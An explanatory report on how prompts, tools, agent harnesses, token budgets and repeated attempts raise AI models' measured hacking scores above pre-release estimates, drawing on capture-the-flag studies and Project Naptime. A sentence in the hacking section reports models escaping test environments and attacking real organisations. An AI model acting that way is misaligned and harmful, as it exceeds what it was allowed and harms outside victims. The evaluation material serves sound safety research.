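# How prompting, tools, agent harnesses and extra compute raise a released AI model's measured capability above its pre-release estimate

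## What a pre-release estimate measures and what users can change afterwards

A pre-release estimate is the level of capability that an AI developer, or a tester it appoints, reports for a model before the public can use it. Developers make these estimates mainly for hazardous skills, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and use them to decide which protections a model needs. After release, users often get more out of the model than the testers did, because they write better prompts, connect it to tools, run it inside better software, or pay for it to work longer.

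### Models, weights and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model seems to remember earlier parts of a conversation because that text is included in its input again.

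On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it needs software that tells it which tools it may use, detects tool requests in its output, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The software is called a harness or, in many sources, a scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, uses the two words interchangeably and applies them to "every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output", including the standing instructions at the start of each prompt.

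A model and its harness together make an agent. Researchers have no agreed definition of "agent", as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives an adequate one: an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

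### From a threat to a published score

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how tests for dangerous capabilities usually work. Testers start with a way a future system could cause harm. They identify lesser skills that a model would show before it had the skill needed to cause that harm, and design proxy tasks for them. Then they try to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until it has sufficient precautions in place.

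A capability threshold is the level of hazardous skill at which a developer's policy requires stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each kind of hazard, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets reaches High. A model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help reaches Critical. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

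For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests but does not prove that the model has crossed a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as work by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In August 2026, preliminary tests of the then unreleased model Astra were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said that government agencies and outside safety organisations would also test the model. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier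 RL Training*, so this paragraph describes the April 2025 version.

Developers publish their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a typical example, describes the training data in general terms, reports tests of refusals, factual errors and deception, and summarises the work of more than 400 outside testers. A long part covers hazardous capabilities, where OpenAI concluded, among other things, that GPT-5 stayed below the High threshold for hacking. For each test in that part, the card describes the tasks, the comparison with earlier models and, in varying detail, the setup. Readers need the setup details to tell what the score measured. For example, Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, allowed the model 50 turns on each challenge.

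### Why so much of the evidence comes from hacking

The hacking tests mostly use two kinds of task. One is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained puzzle in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program, website or encryption to find a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than a hundred public CTFs at high-school, collegiate and professional levels, and gave it a Linux machine with common security tools.

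A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. The model must plan, find weaknesses and chain them together. An all-or-nothing score would hide most of what happens in such a long task, so some testers count milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used 71 CTFs, scored by whether the model captured the flag, and one range, The Last Ones, scored by progress through 32 milestones. McFadyen works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

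Hacking has two advantages for measuring how much a better setup improves a model. First, success is easy to check, since a few lines of code can compare the submitted string with the flag. In medicine, McFadyen and colleagues had to use a second language model to grade the answers, and in biology, laboratory studies are among the resource-intensive evidence that OpenAI calls for only when simpler tests leave doubt. Second, an attack on a simulated network harms nobody as long as the network stays isolated. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments in 2026 and attacked real organisations.

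Hacking may also be a favourable case because success can be checked instantly and with certainty. That suits an agent that works by trial and error, and many hazardous skills can't be checked this way.

### The score as a function of the setup

For a fixed set of tasks and a fixed marking rule, the score depends on six things:

*score* = *f*(*w*, *p*, *t*, *h*, *b*, *k*)

Let *w* stand for the weights, *p* for the prompt, *t* for the tools, *h* for the rest of the harness, *b* for the token budget (the total text the model may read and write in one attempt) and *k* for the number of attempts at each task. Some authors count the prompt and tools as part of the harness. Each factor has its own letter here because experimenters can vary it while holding the others fixed.

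A model's score can depend heavily on k, the number of attempts counted in pass@k. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each CTF puzzle and reported pass@12, the probability that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model solves a puzzle one time in twenty and its attempts are independent, the same weights have a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@12 of 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

A bare statement such as "the model solves 40% of these tasks" is therefore incomplete. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, holds that a capability claim made without stating how the model was elicited is really a claim about a testing configuration. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) argues that when one team tests model A in its best harness and another tests model B in a different one, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend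 that testers replace the single number with a curve of capability against the compute used per task.

Release fixes only the weights, *w*. The user chooses the prompt, decides which tools to connect, writes or downloads a harness, and pays for as many tokens and attempts as seem worthwhile. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can limit some of these choices. It can also replace the weights behind a product name, and the old estimate then no longer describes the model being served. While the weights stay the same, any later gain in score has to come from the other five variables.

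The work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task is elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts;
- tools such as a command line or internet access;
- several candidate answers from which to choose the best;
- an agent harness;
- groups of model instances that criticise one another's work.

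Testers do this before release and users go on doing it afterwards, with more people and more time. Headroom is the difference between what the two reach. If a subscript zero marks the testers' setup, then

*headroom* = max *f*(*w*, *p*, *t*, *h*, *b*, *k*) − *f*(*w*, *p*₀, *t*₀, *h*₀, *b*₀, *k*₀)

where the maximum runs over all the setups that users have found so far. Headroom is therefore always headroom as of some date. It can grow as users find better setups, and it cannot shrink, because nobody has to give up a setup that works. Nor does it have to be large. Testers sometimes have settings that users lack: OpenAI ran its hazard tests of GPT-5 at a higher verbosity than the highest one then on offer to its customers, so that users started from slightly behind.

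In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 100 CTFs and treats 60 solved as its indicative threshold. The testers use a plain prompt, a command line, a simple loop, one million tokens and one attempt at each CTF. The model solves 40. The developer publishes that figure and releases the model, and over the next year users improve the setup one step at a time.

| Setup (all figures invented) | Puzzles solved out of 100 |
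|---|---|
| The testers' setup | 40 |
| The same, with a better prompt and more tools | 45 |
| Also with a harness that keeps notes during long runs | 53 |
| Also with 10 million tokens for each attempt | 62 |
| Also with five attempts at each puzzle | 70 |

The headroom is 70 − 40 = 30 points. The larger token budget raised the score past the developer's threshold of 60 although nobody had changed the weights, and the model proved able to solve half of the 60 puzzles that the testers had marked as failures. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes are made. Ten million tokens added nine puzzles here, but might have added only two in the testers' simple loop, which doesn't keep track of progress over a long run. A gain measured for one method applies to the settings at which the experimenter held the others, so adding up gains from separate experiments can give a badly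 wrong total.

### Why the score is a lower bound

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot would mean testing every possible setup, and testers only ever try a few. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can show what a model is at least able to do but not what else it could do, because no principled method exists for telling whether a team has elicited the best performance available. A model may fail only because it ran out of tokens; McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual test to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. In its own policy, OpenAI likewise calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

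Even an identical setup can fail on one occasion and succeed on another. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed one cyber-range scenario in all 16 of its original attempts, then succeeded once when OpenAI later ran 30 attempts. Chance can explain the difference, because a system with a true success rate of one in thirty has about a 58% probability of failing 16 times in a row.

Successes can also be misread. A model that finds the answer on a website has not shown the skill being tested. For this reason, OpenAI blocked certain sites and reviewed suspicious runs by hand in a biology test with web access. A percentage from a limited number of attempts also has sampling error in both directions, so a score of 40% may by luck be higher than the same setup would get on a repeat. Success on a proxy task proves ability only at the proxy, and Barnett and Thiergart note that real-world performance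 may differ and may well be higher.

Barnett and Thiergart allowed that, for deliberate misuse, testers' failure to draw out a dangerous capability can count as evidence. If the testers are better than any attacker at drawing it out and still fail, attackers will presumably fail too. Testers can gain an advantage by, for example, using a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. But Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or drew out too little of the models' capability, and they doubted that testers could match a well-funded state.

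Their condition is demanding, but among failures that don't meet it, some are still stronger evidence of inability than others. A failure after fifty million tokens in a strong harness is better evidence than a failure after fifty thousand in a weak one. The lower-bound argument is sound, but it is equally compatible with a headroom of one point and of fifty, and only measurement can distinguish between them.

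### Where a change of setup ends

Users can sometimes also change the weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. This produces a new *w*. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, and some developers offer fine-tuning as a paid service. The definition of headroom holds the weights fixed, so it excludes gains from fine-tuning.

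*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader definition that includes fine-tuning, which typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. It reviews five types of "post-training enhancements": tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and data generation. To compare different kinds of gains, it estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than twenty times. AISI gives the same range when it explains why elicitation matters. Because the review combines changes to a model's setup with changes to its weights, its figures don't measure the headroom from setup changes alone.

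The distinction matters for testing because users differ in what they can do. OpenAI calls for its testers to fine-tune a model when it plans to release the weights, and it lists opening a fine-tuning service among the changes that can make an earlier capability report out of date. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, proposed a safety margin for later enhancements by a wider group, including outsiders who steal the weights.

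A model whose safeguards make it refuse a task scores zero on that task, and a user who gets around the refusal removes an obstacle without adding any skill. Testers use helpful-only models to keep refusals out of the score. OpenAI makes such a model through additional training, so its weights differ slightly from those of the model users receive. Comparing its score with what users later achieve therefore means comparing two closely related models.

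## Prompts and simple agent loops

A prompt can raise a model's score by supplying information the model lacks, or by getting it to write useful text before it answers.

### Stating the task and asking for reasoning

Adding information to the prompt can by itself raise a model's score substantially. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) is a set of interactive coding tests, one of which involves answering questions from a database. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, answered 10.5% of the questions correctly with a single try and no description of the database. With the layout of the tables in the prompt, it answered 67.9%. The model had the same skill at writing queries but no longer had to guess the table and column names.

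*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work which found that open-weight models were highly sensitive to changes in prompt formatting that did not alter the meaning.

When a model is asked to write out its reasoning, known as chain of thought, the intermediate steps serve as working memory because the model's output becomes part of its next input. Early chain-of-thought prompts contained worked examples, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and researchers later found that a short general instruction could have the same effect. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, written reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals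 sign.

A planning prompt is an instruction to list the steps of a task before starting it. It suits tasks with predictable steps better than tasks where each result changes what to do next, as often happens in hacking puzzles.

### The ReAct loop

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", mixes written reasoning with tool use. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that, at step *t*, has a context *c*ₜ of everything it has done and observed so far, and chooses an action from a set *A*, such as the commands a computer accepts. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. An action from *L* is called a "thought". It has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation, but the software adds it to the context, where it can influence the next choice. The agent alternates between thought, action and observation.

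Yang and colleagues published a harmless example. The puzzle asks for the name of the TV channel that shows the series with the episode "A Love of a Lifetime", and the answer lies in a database that the model has not seen. GPT-3.5 solved it in seven turns:

1. The model wrote that it should find out which tables exist, and requested a list. The database returned three names, including one table for channels and one for series.
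2. It requested a description of a table's columns.
3. It wrote that the series table has a channel column, and looked up the episode there. The database returned the number 700.
4. It wrote that it now needed the name of channel 700, and searched the channel table by "channel number". The database returned an error, because no such column exists.
5. It wrote that it should check the column names, and requested them.
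6. It wrote that the table has no column for channel numbers, and searched by "id" instead. The database returned "Sky Radio".
7. It wrote that this was the name it needed, and submitted it.

Without the instruction to write thoughts, the same model first queried a table that didn't exist, then invented column names, and used up its ten turns without an answer.

Across all the database questions, ReAct raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 47.3% to 58.7%, and a planning prompt raised it to 49.1%. On a second set of tasks, which used the Linux command line, ReAct lowered the rate from 46.5% to 20.5% and planning lowered it to 28.0%. However, the baseline had an advantage because the software stopped the run as soon as the model had the right answer, while the ReAct and planning agents had to decide when they had finished. This difference probably overstates the loss on the command line and understates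 the gain on the database.

The original evidence for ReAct was mixed too. Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model, on checking factual claims with access to Wikipedia. It scored 60.9% with ReAct, 58.9% with actions alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. On questions that required combining several articles, reasoning alone scored 29.4%, slightly above ReAct's 27.4%. The researchers read a sample of failures on those questions and attributed 56% of the failures under reasoning alone, and none under ReAct, to invented facts or reasoning. ReAct's failures more often came from faulty reasoning, including loops where the model repeated the same step.

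*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on ALFWorld, a text-based household game, to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems. It finds that interleaving thoughts with actions, which had been offered as the explanation, was not the cause. If so, gains from a ReAct prompt on one set of tasks may not carry over to tasks that its examples don't resemble.

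### From 29% to 95% on InterCode-CTF

The best-known measurement of what such prompts add to a hacking score comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. Many of the puzzles are easy. One, described in *Capture the Flags* (2026), requires the solver to run a supplied script and convert the number it prints to binary. Another, listed in *unix-ctf* (2026), is a simple letter-shift cipher.

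In a 2024 study led by Mary Phuong, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 models solved 29% of the set. Later that year, Talor Abramovich and colleagues reached 72% with EnIGMA, a harness with special interactive tools. Turtayev and colleagues wanted to see how well ordinary methods would do. They removed 15 puzzles because twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two needed vision, and one had an answer that no longer matched its website.

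The team started from the benchmark's original loop, which allowed ten actions, showed the agent only the last five exchanges and cut each output to 500 characters. Then they made general fixes. The agent now saw its whole history, with outputs of up to 3,500 characters, and had two more turns, because agents had often found the flag too late to submit it. The team switched to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work, and installed the programs that the model had tried to use. A "structured output" setting made the model give its commands in a form the harness could read reliably.

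They tried several designs on this base. The planning agent listed the available files, wrote a plan, and planned again midway. The ReAct agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for both thoughts and actions. Tree of Thoughts generated five candidate actions at a time and pursued the most promising. The final design, ReAct&Plan, gave the ReAct agent 30 turns and added one planning step before turn 12, in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, wrote the plan.

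| Agent | Model | Solved in one attempt (of 85) | Solved in several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | GPT-4o | 26 | 43 (ten attempts) |
| Original loop | GPT-4 | 40 | 53 (ten attempts) |
| Original loop | o1-preview | 49 | not run |
| Planning | not stated | 56 | not run |
| Tree of Thoughts | not stated | 62 | not run |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 71 | 76 (five attempts) |
| ReAct&Plan | GPT-4o, with a plan by o1-preview | 76 | 81 (five attempts) |

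The last figure, 81 of 85, is the 95% result. To find out which parts mattered, the team changed one component of the final agent at a time, always with five attempts. The agent solved ten fewer puzzles with the smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, eight fewer without structured output, and four fewer with ten turns instead of 30. It solved three fewer without the plan, three fewer without the extra programs, and three fewer when each command was limited to ten seconds instead of five minutes. It solved two fewer when GPT-4o wrote the plan instead of o1-preview.

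These losses don't show how much each component added when it was introduced. With five attempts the agent was close to the maximum, so another attempt could often make up for a missing part. The changes also overlap. A ten-turn run ends before the planning step at turn 12, so it also lost its plan unless the team moved that step. Results varied between identical runs, so differences of two or three puzzles could be chance. Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but they didn't test the final agent with the thoughts removed. The closest evidence of its effect is that ReAct solved 15 more puzzles than the planning agent, which had the same general repairs.

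### How much of the rise the setup explains

The 29%, 72% and 95% scores differ in more than the setup. The 29% belongs to Gemini 1.0, a model family that was weak at these puzzles. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) reports that the largest Gemini 1.0 model only marginally outperformed the open-source Lemur-70B-Chat. Turtayev and colleagues don't name the model behind EnIGMA's 72%.

The teams also used different sets of puzzles, though this hardly changes DeepMind's score. Turtayev and colleagues report that score as 24 of 81 but list 22 exclusions, which would leave 78 puzzles. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a version of the test for the AI Security Institute's software, lists 26 exclusions, which would leave 74. DeepMind's score is between 30% and 32% with any of these totals. Palisade also gained little by keeping seven puzzles that DeepMind had dropped. Without them, its score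 would be between 95% and 100%, depending on how many of its four failures were among the seven.

The exclusions matter more for EnIGMA, which solved 72 of the full set of 100 puzzles, including the 15 that Palisade discarded as unsolvable. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, it solved 72 of the other 85, or 85%.

The number of attempts widens the gap further. Palisade reached 95% by counting a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts for the two earlier results. With one attempt, ReAct&Plan solved 89%, so its lead over EnIGMA could be as small as four or five percentage points, which a difference between models could explain.

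The best measure of the setup's contribution comes from Palisade's own runs with GPT-4o. The model solved 26 of 85 puzzles (31%) in the original loop with one attempt. It solved 79 (93%) in the ReAct&Plan agent with five attempts and with GPT-4o also writing the plan. The setup added 62 percentage points with the weights unchanged. The paper's summary chart understates this gain because the 49 it shows for the original loop is o1-preview's score. With one attempt in both setups, ReAct and the general repairs raised GPT-4o's score from 26 puzzles to 71.

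GPT-4o happened to start at almost the same level as Gemini 1.0, about 30%, so the setup accounts for nearly all of GPT-4o's rise to about 95%. The setup's effect on Gemini 1.0 is unknown because Palisade ran only OpenAI models. The same agent solved ten fewer puzzles with GPT-4o-mini, which shows that a weaker model gains less from it. The widely quoted jump from 29% to 95% therefore doesn't measure how much DeepMind's testers missed.

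The 62-point gain is also partly due to the weak starting agent, which was easy to improve because it forgot everything older than five exchanges and could run out of turns after finding the flag but before submitting it. The team also refined its agent over several weeks on the same puzzles it used for the final score. This tends to inflate the result, though users who care about a particular task can refine an agent on it in the same way.

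Memorised answers may also distort the scores. An agent running on the older GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other puzzles, which suggests that some had been in its training data. Turtayev and colleagues then told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. They thought these seven puzzles might be easy, but could not rule out partial contamination. Memorised flags would also have helped GPT-4o in the original loop, so they explain a high final score better than they explain a rise of 53 puzzles. Public puzzle sets seem to inflate scores. In *CTFusion* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 16.9% of an established set but 7.1% of the puzzles in live contests, though some of the live puzzles may also have been harder.

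InterCode-CTF has been of little use for testing leading models since 2024, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs in general may be approaching saturation. The ReAct loop has become standard among testers. UK AISI includes it as a ready-made agent in its testing software, and Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a version of DeepMind's hacking challenges, uses it by default and encourages the model to continue if it gives up. Testers who use these tools already have much of what Palisade added in 2024, so that part no longer gives users an advantage over them.

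### Prompt wording and reasoning models

GPT-4o needed a prompt to make it reason at length. Developers now train reasoning models to do this unprompted, so prompting should raise their measured capability less.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) compared three prompts on eight reasoning models, using 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. One prompt just asked for the answer, another cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method of reasoning, and the third demanded only a single letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. But accuracy fell by up to eight points when Ku switched off the thinking phase in the two models that allowed it.

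The strongest models had almost no room to improve on this test, so a better prompt could hardly have raised their scores. Two small models that scored around 60% also showed no significant difference between prompts, but their results varied too much to show that the prompts worked equally well. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that rewording a prompt made no significant difference to how well three reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning. Neither experiment involved a long task with tools, where a prompt can also affect how the agent explores and when it gives up.

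In other settings, asking for reasoning still raises or lowers scores substantially. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested 13 models on spatial puzzles of varying difficulty, with and without a reasoning prompt. At one difficulty level, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, most of the open-weight models lost between 14 and 27 points, largely because they stopped giving their answers in the required format. Testing every model with the same prompt can therefore badly underestimate some of them, and the choice of prompt affects which ones.

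## Tools and feedback from the environment

Tools give a model information from outside its weights, which prompting it to reason at length does not. A model that can run programs, for example, can test its answer and correct it before submitting it.

### Why a single reply often fails

A model might be asked to write an input that crashes a program. To answer in one reply, it has to predict what every relevant line of the program will do with that input. This often includes exact arithmetic, which language models do unreliably. One wrong number can make the answer wrong, and the model gets no sign of the mistake.

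Suppose an answer contains 50 details and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that one reply gets all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Twenty separate replies raise the chance of at least one success only to about 10%, because each reply starts from scratch. If the model can instead run its answer, see which details are wrong, and redo those once, each detail has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that a single corrected answer gets all 50 right is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

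These numbers are invented, and real errors are rarely independent. A model may misread a program the same way every time, in which case extra replies help even less, but an error message can still expose the mistake.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

In April 2024, researchers at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024), a set of security tests for language models. Among other things, they tested whether models could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. They generated most of the programs at random so that a model couldn't have memorised the solutions, and they averaged each model's scores over several queries. No model did very well, and the researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in this field "in their present states". GPT-4 Turbo's score was a benchmark baseline rather than a pre-release estimate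 by its developer, OpenAI.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who search for security flaws at Google Project Zero, thought that Meta had posed the tasks in an "unrealistically difficult" way. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single field containing the input, without any reasoning. Human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it many times. Glazunov and Brand argued that a test that forbids this could miss a breakthrough in what models can do.

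In June 2024 they reported results from Project Naptime, a harness they had been developing since mid-2023. It encouraged the model to write out its reasoning and gave it four tools:

- a code browser, which shows the source of a chosen function and the places that use it;
- Python, for exact calculations and for building inputs;
- a debugger, which runs the program on an input and shows the values it holds at a chosen line;
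- a reporter, with which the model declares success or gives up.

Naptime automatically tested the model's claims of success, typically by checking whether the program had crashed. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps.

One published run shows the value of feedback. GPT-4 read the program's functions one after another, correctly identified the flaw, then built an input in Python and ran the program on it. The program stopped with an error before it reached the flaw, because the input lacked a number required near the start. GPT-4 worked out from the error message what was missing, added the number and ran the program again, and this time the program crashed. GPT-4's bare answer to the same challenge under Meta's prompt has the same fault as that first input, but Meta's format gave the model no chance to test its answer and discover the fault.

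### What tools and repeated attempts each added

Naptime's first test concerned buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory and overwrites adjacent data. The model had to exploit one to make the program print a score it could not otherwise reach. Glazunov and Brand ran each model both with Meta's prompt and in Naptime, allowed up to 20 attempts at each challenge, and counted the best one.

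| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Tools alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71, while repeated attempts alone raised it to 0.20. Together they raised it to the maximum of 1.00. Tools account for at least 70% of the total gain, whichever is added first.

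Glazunov and Brand advertised an improvement of "up to 20x", which compares the score of 0.05 in Meta's paper with a score of 1.00 that GPT-4 Turbo needed ten attempts to reach. When both sides had one attempt, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.71, or about 35 times. With 20 attempts each, it rose from 0.20 to 1.00, or five times. The differences in score are a better guide than these multiples, which are unstable because the starting scores are so close to zero.

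The marking scheme makes repeated attempts without tools look more useful than they were. A model could get half marks for an input whose length fell within a four-byte range, and every success with Meta's prompt earned only half marks in this way, so repeated attempts produced no full solutions. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.20 means it earned half marks on about 40% of the challenges in 20 attempts. The GPT models hit the right length more often than the Gemini models because their guesses varied more. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with Meta's prompt to level off at around 0.50.

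A Naptime attempt also used more computation than a single short reply, but that can't explain the whole gain, since 20 replies with Meta's prompt scored 0.20 and one Naptime run of at most 16 steps scored 0.71. A more serious complication is that Naptime let the model reason as well as use tools. Glazunov and Brand didn't report a run with reasoning and no tools, so the gain credited to tools includes any gain that reasoning alone would have produced.

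### Where tools needed repeated attempts to help

The second test covered a wider range of memory errors, and the model had to make each program crash. Two corrections to this test affected the scores about as much as some of the tools did. The first was adding AddressSanitizer, software that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. Without it, the program might keep running after an input triggered the error, and the original marking could miss it. Adding AddressSanitizer doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt and one attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32.

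The second correction removed an unintended shortcut. Some generated programs contained a check that stopped the program when it met an unexpected character, and this was marked as a crash. A model could therefore pass without finding the planted flaw. When Glazunov and Brand removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's best score in Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Their headline comparison for this test, 0.24 to 0.76, uses the version with the shortcut. The 0.24 is also higher than the 0.16 that Meta's paper reports for GPT-4 Turbo, so it presumably belongs to another model.

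With both corrections in place, the scores for GPT-4 Turbo were:

| Setup | 1 attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Repeated attempts and tools each added 0.06 on their own, but together they added 0.29, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. A likely reason is that repeated replies to Meta's prompt soon stopped producing anything new, since scores levelled off within 20 attempts, whereas in Naptime the model could investigate and test a different idea in each run. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several ideas within one run, but they found this highly inefficient and started new runs instead.

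A tester who adds tools without extra attempts, or extra attempts without tools, may therefore conclude that the addition hardly matters. On the buffer-overflow test, however, GPT-4 Turbo gained most of its score from tools on the first attempt.

On the version with the shortcut, increasing the number of steps per attempt from 16 to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over 20 attempts from 0.60 to 0.76.

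### Models that gained little

On the buffer-overflow test, tools raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.01 to 0.04 with one attempt, and from 0.19 to 0.21 with 20 attempts. On the corrected memory test, two models did slightly worse with tools when given one attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.27 to 0.22. To succeed in Naptime, a model has to request the right source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result. Glazunov and Brand observed that smaller models had trouble doing all of these reliably in one run.

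At least one low score came from the prompt rather than from weakness with tools. The prompt for the buffer-overflow test, like Meta's, didn't mention that the model needed to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with the same tools. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to benefit too but reported no test of it, so the table may understate how much tools could help that model as well.

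*Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 professional-level CTFs, provides another example of tools lowering a model's score. It tested two models with an interactive terminal in place of separate commands, counting the best of three attempts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 17.5% to 20.0%, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10.0%. Web search raised Claude's score by 2.5 points and lowered GPT-4o's by the same amount. Since 2.5 points is a single task, only GPT-4o's 7.5-point fall with the terminal is much evidence of an effect. *Cybench* suggests that a more flexible tool also gives the model more to manage. The agent had only 15 turns and kept only the last three exchanges in its memory, which left little room for learning to use a new tool.

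A model's experience with a tool may matter too. *debug-gym* (2025) gave models a debugger for ordinary programming errors and found that the strongest models made some use of it, while cheaper ones used it much less. The paper suggests that training data may contain few records of people debugging step by step.

### Interactive tools on hacking puzzles

A command line can also limit the feedback a model gets. Some test environments ran one command at a time and returned its output only after it finished. People working on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges often need to exchange messages with a server or pause a program partway through, which a model in these environments couldn't do.

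Talor Abramovich and colleagues built EnIGMA, the harness behind the 72% score on InterCode-CTF, to remove this obstacle. It let a model use a debugger and a server connection while both kept running. Their paper, *EnIGMA*, reports that the new tools improved performance substantially across 390 challenges from four sets. It also describes "soliloquizing", in which a model makes up a tool's output instead of running the tool, and so gets no feedback from it.

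In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a similar change. They tested a GPT-4 Turbo agent that could look up relevant security knowledge, with a basic command line and then with an improved environment, making one attempt at each puzzle. The agent solved 61 of 100 InterCode-CTF puzzles with the basic command line and 73 with the improved environment. On 200 harder puzzles from a university-run competition, it solved 8 and 18, respectively.

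In the improved environment, the agent could exchange messages with a server line by line, and it had a better decompiler, a program that turns finished software back into readable code. When it used certain tools, it also received hints that Ji and colleagues had written after watching models get stuck. Some of the gain therefore came from advice rather than the tools themselves.

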